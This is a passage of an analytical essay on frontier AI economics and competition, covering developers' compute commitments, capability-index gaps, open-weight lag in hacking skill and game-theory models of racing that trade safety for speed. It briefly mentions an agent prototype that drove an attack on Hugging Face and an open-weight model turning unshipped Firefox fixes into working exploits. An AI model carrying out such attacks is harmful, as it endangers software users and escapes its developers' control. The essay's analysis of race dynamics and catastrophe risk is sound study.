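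Anthropic owns less hardware. The Standard reports that it has instead committed to spend about \$895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About \$69.8 billion falls due in the year from the end of September, slightly more than the \$67.8 billion in revenue Anthropic would receive in a year at its third-quarter rate. About \$447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or roughly \$105 billion a year. If computing continued to take 57% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average about \$185 billion in revenue a year over that period, 2.7 times its current rate.

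Anthropic has beaten ambitious targets before. In November 2025 it expected revenue of \$15.2 billion in 2026 and \$70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). It made more than twice the 2026 figure in nine months, and its third-quarter rate is already close to the 2028 figure. OpenAI's plans depend on similar growth. In February 2026 it forecast more than \$280 billion of revenue by 2030 and planned to spend about \$600 billion by then, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US\$280bil by 2030* (2026).

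Chatbot subscriptions alone seem unlikely to bring in such sums. A system that could do a wide range of paid work might, even if it weren't AGI. If employers paid a fifth of the equivalent wage for work done by AI, OpenAI would earn \$280 billion a year from systems that did work worth \$1.4 trillion in wages, about 2.3% of Mechanize's figure for total wages worldwide. The investments therefore push developers towards broader and more autonomous systems, which buyers also prefer because they want finished work. But a company could repay its investors well before it had automated most intellectual work.

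The pressure on Anthropic comes more from fixed spending commitments and uncertain revenue than from a shortage of cash. Mowshowitz says it had raised \$141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about \$131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. With the money from the share sale, it might have around \$237 billion, roughly half of what it has committed to spend by 2030. Its founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on most important matters, so impatient shareholders can't easily overrule them. But according to The Indian Express, around 80% of the commitments in the draft prospectus, then at least \$518 billion, could not be canceled or required payment whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Many of its largest customers, by contrast, can cut their spending without much notice, and two customers brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

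### Whether one company would end up with the market

The high cost of training might also lead to monopoly. In 2023 the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. If two developers each spend \$10 billion to train equally good models and split the customers, each has to recover \$10 billion from half the market. A single developer could charge less and still make money. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less capable models, because many more companies could afford to train one.

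In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers, but thought that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. (Economies of scope are savings from making several products together, as when one general model replaces ten specialised ones.) They were particularly concerned that the market might "tip", with a small advantage bringing one developer more customers and money to widen its lead, and that companies controlling an important input, such as cloud computing, might favour their own models or those of their partners.

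No single company has come to dominate the market so far. In late 2025 OpenAI's expected annualised revenue was more than four times Anthropic's expected revenue for the year. By September 2026 the two were probably about level, based on a figure of about \$68 billion for OpenAI that was meant to be comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI's larger business, better-known products and earlier start did not preserve its lead in sales. One reason is that a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, although staff habits and connections to company data make switching harder over time.

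Korinek and Vipra's worry about suppliers has proved more accurate. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and sell rival models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its big cloud partners increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants. It has had to get some of that capacity from other companies, including SpaceXAI. A small developer would have much less bargaining power, and few companies could raise \$107 billion to improve theirs. For now the economics favour a few very large companies more than a single one. Monopoly would become more likely if training costs kept rising faster than the market grew, or if automated research let one developer improve much faster than the rest.

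### Cheap models and slow returns

Many buyers don't need a frontier model. Hindustan Times reports that some investors doubt whether Anthropic can withstand competition from open-source companies that offer cheaper tools. In the earlier example of a business that sends 95% of its tasks to a small, cheap model, the frontier developer loses 95% of its revenue from that customer. It still gets about 72% of what the customer now spends, because the few hard tasks are much more expensive. Cheap models can therefore greatly shrink the market for frontier models while the developer of the best model still gets most of the money customers spend.

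Buyers' profits have risen more slowly than developers' sales. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, only 39% of respondents said that AI had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, and most of those put AI's share of that profit below 5%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. Both studies predate current AI agents, so they are better evidence of how slowly companies change than of what AI can do now.

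The amount of work AI does is also a poor guide to how much gets finished. By September 2026, Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, but the company's headcount grew by about 170% in a year. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and sell the result. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from \$1.4 million to more than \$6.6 million, but that mostly reflects demand for its models and could have happened even if its programmers had become no faster.

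Google leads in search, but its managers have acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising revenue as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua. Google may have to offer the AI products anyway, because people who want an AI answer can get one from a competitor.

Many large companies have adopted AI, but often on a small scale. Khaleej Times reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least \$100,000 over 12 months. That minimum is less than the cost of one engineer at such a company. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

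Weak returns for buyers could eventually slow development by making investors less willing to fund it. In the short run, they might speed it up. A developer that must pay for its data centres even when sales are weak, and whose customers can leave, may try to keep those customers by releasing a more capable model sooner.

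## How large the gaps between developers are, and whether they last

How much a developer gains by releasing a model early depends on how close its rivals are. The best public measure of that gap is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model.

### How the index works

No single test can track progress for long, because early models all score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore estimates a difficulty and a slope for each test, and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. If a model has capability $C$ and a test has difficulty $d$ and slope $s$, the model's expected score is

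$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C-d)}}$$

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 155 should score 73%, so the test separates them well. Models at 165 and 170 should score 95% and 98%, so Epoch needs a harder test to tell them apart.

Epoch fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The index leaves out any model with fewer than four test results. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

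Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, which inflates their scores. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds tests or models and recalculates. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In September, the gap between the same two models was 10.7 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 2.9-point revision equals about two and a half months of progress.

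### Who has been in front

GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. No later model has held it for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4 up to June 2026, and half of them led for about seven weeks or less.

Those figures make leads look more fragile than they have been, because developers often overtake their own models. In the September data, the top place passed from one developer to another only nine times:

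| Developer in front | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February – April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April – June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June – September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March – April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April – November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November – December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 – June 2026 | 180 |
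| Anthropic | from June 2026 | |

OpenAI led for about 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026. This gives some support to the view that one developer will lead, but OpenAI's rivals were rarely far behind, and some changes of leader involved gaps too small to be sure who was ahead. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, when the margin of error on each score is about three points either way. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, more recently counted 12 changes of leader.

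The distances between developers are more informative than the order. These are the best models that Epoch had scored by the middle of August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, with each gap converted into months at 14 points a year:

| Developer | Best scored model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
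| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Two American developers were nearly tied, and six others were about five months behind them, within about two points of one another. Google's position is probably better than it looks, because the model compared was from Flash, its line of smaller models. The Chinese developers were closer to the lead than usual. Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

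A small group of developers leads, with a second group close behind. If takeoff took less than a year, Anthropic and OpenAI might both finish it before Google or Moonshot got very far, which would still leave two leaders rather than one.

### How soon everyone gets the same capability

Open-weight models limit how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed model (one that people can use only through its developer). Its earlier estimate was three months, or about seven points.

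At 14 points a year, gaining eight points should take almost seven months, not four. The difference comes from how Epoch measures the lag. For each day, it finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. It recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test results and treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag is six months.

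Epoch gives two reasons why even this figure could be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. And closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch's test of whether models can reason about assembling IKEA furniture.

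Followers that lag by four months may also take longer than that to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the frontier reached the followers' current score, so it can look short when the frontier has just made a large jump that followers have yet to match.

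### The gap in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute is worried about that kind of jump. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

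The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about \$85 with the Claude models, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. The simulated networks also have no defenders who fight back. AISI also cautions that the closed models GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest advances in hacking ability it has seen. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that open-weight developers can repeat those advances.

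Later results suggest that open-weight models did not catch up quickly in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Yet Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of Google's best scored model on Epoch's general index, so a developer can be close overall and far behind in a dangerous skill. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 the best of them.

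A model six months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. At the end of October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about \$1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back.

### Leads that rankings miss

Epoch dates a model by its release, but the developer has it earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place with 144.6 points, but o3 scored 147.1 when it came out. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the announcement and the release, but Google's 16 days in first place probably reflected release dates rather than a real lead.

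*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly gave Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws before the public could use the model. Epoch's index lists an early version without a score, so for at least five weeks it showed OpenAI in front without ranking a possible leader. Vulnerability disclosures suggest that the model mattered. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, although other tools may have found some of them.

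Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch lists as unreleased, has no score either. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the prototype that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for customers. These cases don't show that one developer is secretly far ahead, because all the developers hold models back. Differences in how long they wait distort the ranking. Suppose developer A releases a model one month after developer B releases an equally good one. If A finished its model five months before releasing it and B finished only two months before, A was actually two months ahead.

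Unpublished research is even harder to see. Two developers can have equally good models today even if one of them knows how to train a much better model next. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment protect that kind of knowledge.

Rankings also leave out computing power. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out four months later and scored only 3.5 points lower. Training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as training GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. More chips don't guarantee a better model, but they do determine how many copies of a model a developer can run. If AI does the research, running more copies is like having more researchers, so two developers whose models have the same score could be working at very different speeds.

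### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's October assessment is the best outside measurement so far. It attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, but it covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is pulling away or its rivals have sped up just as much.

We can't tell that from the developers' own figures either, because each company measures something different. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% were a share of working time and Claude did it instantly, research would be only $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. METR's larger estimate is possible if Claude also helps a good deal with work that people lead.

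Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can save time, but OpenAI couldn't run thousands of copies without hiring people to supervise them. Naam's argument that AI is progressing more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted also rests on work inside OpenAI.

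If automated research were already speeding up a developer's progress, its scores should eventually rise faster, but they hadn't by the summer. Epoch AI found that the best scores since September 2024 fit a straight line, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's main releases of July 2026 were both about two points below it. This is weak evidence against a speed-up, because a developer that doubled its pace would gain only 3.5 extra points in three months, about as much as the error in a single score. The developer might also take months to release the results. Globaia now gives the best score as 174. Epoch's line reaches about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 165 to 174. A score at the top of that range could be an early sign of acceleration, or it could come from Epoch recalculating the scale.

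### A precedent from 2024

Something like a sudden speed-up at one developer has happened before. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best scores rose by about 6 points a year among earlier kinds of model and have risen by 14 a year among reasoning models.

Just before the release, OpenAI's best model was about one point behind Anthropic's. When the full o1 came out on 17 December, OpenAI led its nearest rival by 7.5 points. If the o3 model it announced three days later was already as good as the version it eventually released, the real lead was about 12 points.

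OpenAI's lead did not last. DeepSeek and Google released reasoning models in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. OpenAI's lead among publicly released models fell to 3 points, then to less than 1, and Google passed it at the end of March. Even counting o3, which was not yet released, OpenAI was then only about 2.4 points ahead. Rivals took four to five months to copy the idea, and the lead was mostly gone within seven months.

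The comparison is encouraging for people who expect many developers, but reasoning was a training method that other companies could use once they knew it worked. Automated research might be harder to copy, because it requires both a model that can already do the work and the hardware to run many copies of it.

### How a three-month lead could widen

Suppose two developers each advance by 15 index points a year, about the rate Epoch AI has found since April 2024, and one is three months, or 3.75 points, behind the other. At some level of capability, a developer's models become good enough at research to triple the developer's rate of progress to 45 points a year, and the leader reaches that level first.

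| Months after the leader crosses | Leader, relative to the threshold | Follower | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | +3.75 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | +7.5 | −1.25 | 8.75 |
| 3 | +11.25 | 0 | 11.25 |
| 6 | +22.5 | +11.25 | 11.25 |

The gap in points triples, then stops growing because the follower has sped up too. But the follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. If five points still corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the leader's systems would go from handling tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower's to tasks 4.8 times as long. A twofold speed-up, which is closer to what METR found at Anthropic, would leave a gap of 7.5 points.

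The result depends on the follower having to cross the threshold by itself. Suppose one month after the leader crosses, the follower learns enough from a leak to work at the same speed. The gap then stops growing at 6.25 points. At the new pace, 6.25 points takes 1.7 months to cover, so the leader has lost almost half of its lead in time even though its lead in capability has grown. If the follower stole the finished model and had the hardware to run it, the gap would close completely.

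The leader could also lose its advantage by selling access to its best model, because rivals could use the model for their own research without having reached the threshold. So a developer that wanted to keep its lead would have a reason to withhold its best research model. The public rankings would not include that model, and outsiders watching them would see the gap stay the same or even shrink.

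### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Tripling the speed of research may require more than good AI researchers. They can come up with ideas and write code very cheaply, but testing the ideas means training models, which takes chips. A developer with a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips might just have more experiments waiting to run. People who doubt that a shortage of chips will hold progress back reply that better researchers get more out of each chip, because they choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and find ways to train models with less computation.

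Economists have a standard formula for this kind of disagreement. With computing power $K$ and research labour $L$, both measured relative to today, and with equal weight on each, the speed of research relative to today is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 30 while the number of chips stays the same. If $\rho = -1$, research becomes 1.9 times as fast, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than twice as fast. If $\rho = -0.2$, it becomes 4.1 times as fast, and the limit is 32 times as fast. The tripling in the example is therefore impossible if $\rho = -1$, but needs only about 12 times as much labour if $\rho = -0.2$. It is hard to tell from past data which value is closer, because developers have expanded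 their research staff and their computing power at the same time.

Computing power isn't fixed either. A June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which means it has more than tripled each year. A shortage that limits research this year could ease by next year, at least for developers that can afford to build more data centres.

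If a shortage limited both developers in the example to 1.5 times their old speed, the gap would grow only to 5.6 points. A shortage that affected only the follower would be much worse for it. Suppose it crosses the threshold three months after the leader, as before, but has only enough chips to double its speed, to 30 points a year. The gap then keeps growing in both points and months, and a year after crossing, the follower is 26 points and seven months behind.

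## How competition affects speed and safety

A developer that is behind can try to catch up by skipping tests, which gives the leader a reason to skip them too. Researchers have studied this mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice.

### How much safety a lead buys

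*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a simple model that later work on AI races often cites. Several teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is a success with probability $s$ and a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

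A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e = 0$, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if $e = 1$, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s_{top} - \Delta$, where $s_{top}$ is the leader's safety. That would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets $1 - e$ with probability $s_{top}$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

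$$s_{top} - \Delta \le s_{top}(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s_{top} \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. With the smaller lead, the second team could win only by cutting its safety to about 0.2, which is no better for it than the $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

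This supports the argument that a lead gives its holder time for caution, but the lead here is measured against the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution, not in months. A lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that boost. Halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill. With $\mu$ and enmity both at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

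| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk rises because the typical gap between first and second place shrinks. However, more teams mean less risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If $\mu = 5$, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take big risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

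In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because no team can tell that a rival is close behind. Public rankings such as the Epoch Capabilities Index give developers more of the information that makes the modelled race more dangerous. But real developers always know something, and when enmity is moderate, as in the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

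Racing also lowers the teams' own payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's average payoff. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, this is three quarters of the average safety level. The payoff is 0.25 if they race with full information and would be 0.75 if both took every precaution. But a team that took every precaution alone would usually lose the race to one that didn't.

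A government could deliberately give one developer a large lead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a big enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety as high as the government likes, because that developer can win the race and still be careful. The government would have to pick the right developer and trust it afterwards.

### Why more firms may mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. The paper finds that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry invests more in speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

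A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and that $n$ equal firms together spend 50 of their 100 units that way. A firm that moves one unit from safety to speed improves its chance of winning by about

$$\frac{1 - 1/n}{50}$$

A monopolist gains nothing from cutting safety, while a firm gains one percentage point when there are two firms and 1.8 points when there are ten. The safety a firm gives up matters only if it wins, which has a 50% chance with two firms and a 10% chance with ten. So as the number of firms grows, each firm gains more from cutting safety and has less reason to worry about the result.

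Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

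For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever builds it. If it goes well, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. If it ends in catastrophe, every firm loses 300. Winning is then worth $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$, and losing is worth $-90$. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather win.

Making the catastrophe ten times as bad would lower both values by 810 and leave the gap between them at 70. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about when firms deploy AGI. The catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff, so its size cancels out and doesn't deter anyone. The argument holds only if firms can't affect the risk. If a firm's caution makes a catastrophe less likely, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to be careful.

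The critical number of firms also affects whether limiting resources such as computing power makes AGI safer. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also make doom less likely, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, more resources make doom more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is also an argument for merging projects.

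The assumption of a fixed pool fits when several developers compete for the same scarce chips and researchers. It fits less well when a new developer brings new money, as Anthropic did when it raised more than \$107 billion.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model could explain why AI companies call for regulation while they invest billions in developing AI faster. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to cut back on safety. This is plausible, but, as Hanson warned, a company might also favour rules because it can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals can.

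### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make a developer slower. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that have each finished an AI system and must decide when to release it. In the first period, each firm can release its system or test it privately. In the second, a firm that tested can release its system if the test found no problem. A test never raises a false alarm but may miss a danger. Releasing the system reveals for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't.

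A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if its owner has the whole market. An unsafe one costs its owner $L$ in liability. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps a share $k > 1/2$ of the market after the other enters.

Suppose that each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that $L = 4.5$, and that tests are perfect. Releasing early then loses $0.2 \times 4.5 - 0.8 = 0.1$ on average in the first period, and teaches the firms nothing that a test would not. Suppose also that the chance of both systems being safe is 72%, that $k = 0.7$ and that the two periods count equally. These are a firm's expected profits:

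| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Test first | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release now and earn 0.39 each, although each would have earned 0.44 if both had tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If early release secured only 60% of the market, there would be two equilibria, because each firm would test if it expected the other to test and rush if it expected the other to rush, which they describe as fear of missing out. At 55%, both firms would test first.

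Firms may wait too long to release their systems when the systems are so alike that they are either all safe or all unsafe. If tests are also poor, a firm can best find out whether its system is safe by letting a rival release first. Each might then hold back, hoping the other will take the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both released. As the chance of danger rises, the outcome tends to shift from a race to the bottom, to too much waiting, and then to a point where neither firm would release early even if they coordinated.

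When developers build similar systems, they can learn from each other's experience. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, gave other developers information about agents like their own, and they didn't have to run the experiment themselves. Similarity also makes a race to the bottom more likely, because there is a greater chance that both systems will prove safe and compete later, and an early start is worth more when there is a competitor. Most frontier developers use similar methods, so both effects could matter.

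The assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for loss of control, when people can no longer withdraw the system. Making firms pay more for harm has only a limited effect in this model. Choi and colleagues show that the right level of liability could make the firms' joint interests match society's, but each firm could still gain by moving before the other.

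### Gan's model of a race through takeoff

In the November 2026 preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to estimate how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. No journal has reviewed the paper, and its most important inputs are the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

Takeoff here is the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. Every lab's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, and better models also speed up research by a factor of ten over the period.

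In this model, more capable AI systems are more dangerous, and training them faster is more dangerous too. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up but also means spending longer with dangerous systems. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only make things worse.

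A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's business. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

Consider one of three labs deciding whether to finish a month later. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its rivals are more likely to win the prize. The delay is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of survival by at least 2.75% in proportion. But the lab's own systems create only a third of the industry's danger, so the same delay at all three labs would have to improve that chance by about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody loses ground, so 0.25% is enough. For $N$ labs, a monthly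 discount rate $r$, a prize that makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the labs' total value, and a contest sensitivity $\kappa$, the improvement that racing labs require is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.25\% + 7.5\% \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 8.3\%$$

These are the main results:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
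| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row's 18 months and 75% are assumptions. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's example, assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and set the contest's sensitivity to head starts so that they would choose that share. The common rule's 69 months and 6% follow from these and the other assumptions. If the contest were half as sensitive to head starts, the three labs would take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe.

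The common rule is also much closer to a halt than to a modest slowdown. If labs put $x$ per cent of their computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts $T$ months, where

$$2^{T/12} \approx 1 + 1.83\sqrt{50/x}$$

Cutting $x$ from 50 to 0.06 makes takeoff less than four times as long, because the labs keep adding hardware. By month 69 they have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it is more than three times as much as 50% was in the first month. It is hard to see who would pay for that hardware while the models barely improved for years. A developer like Anthropic, which relies on frequent releases to keep its customers, would struggle to fund it.

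Labs in this model race for two reasons. They are in a contest for the prize, and each counts only part of the danger it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. Either reason alone would lead labs to use only a few per cent of their computing power for capability research, because ignoring two thirds of the danger makes every advantage of speed count three times as much.

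The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the assumed chance is below about 11.8%, the labs would go faster than 50% speed even without a contest, so no contest would lead them to choose 50%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

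### More labs, shared findings and one lab's restraint

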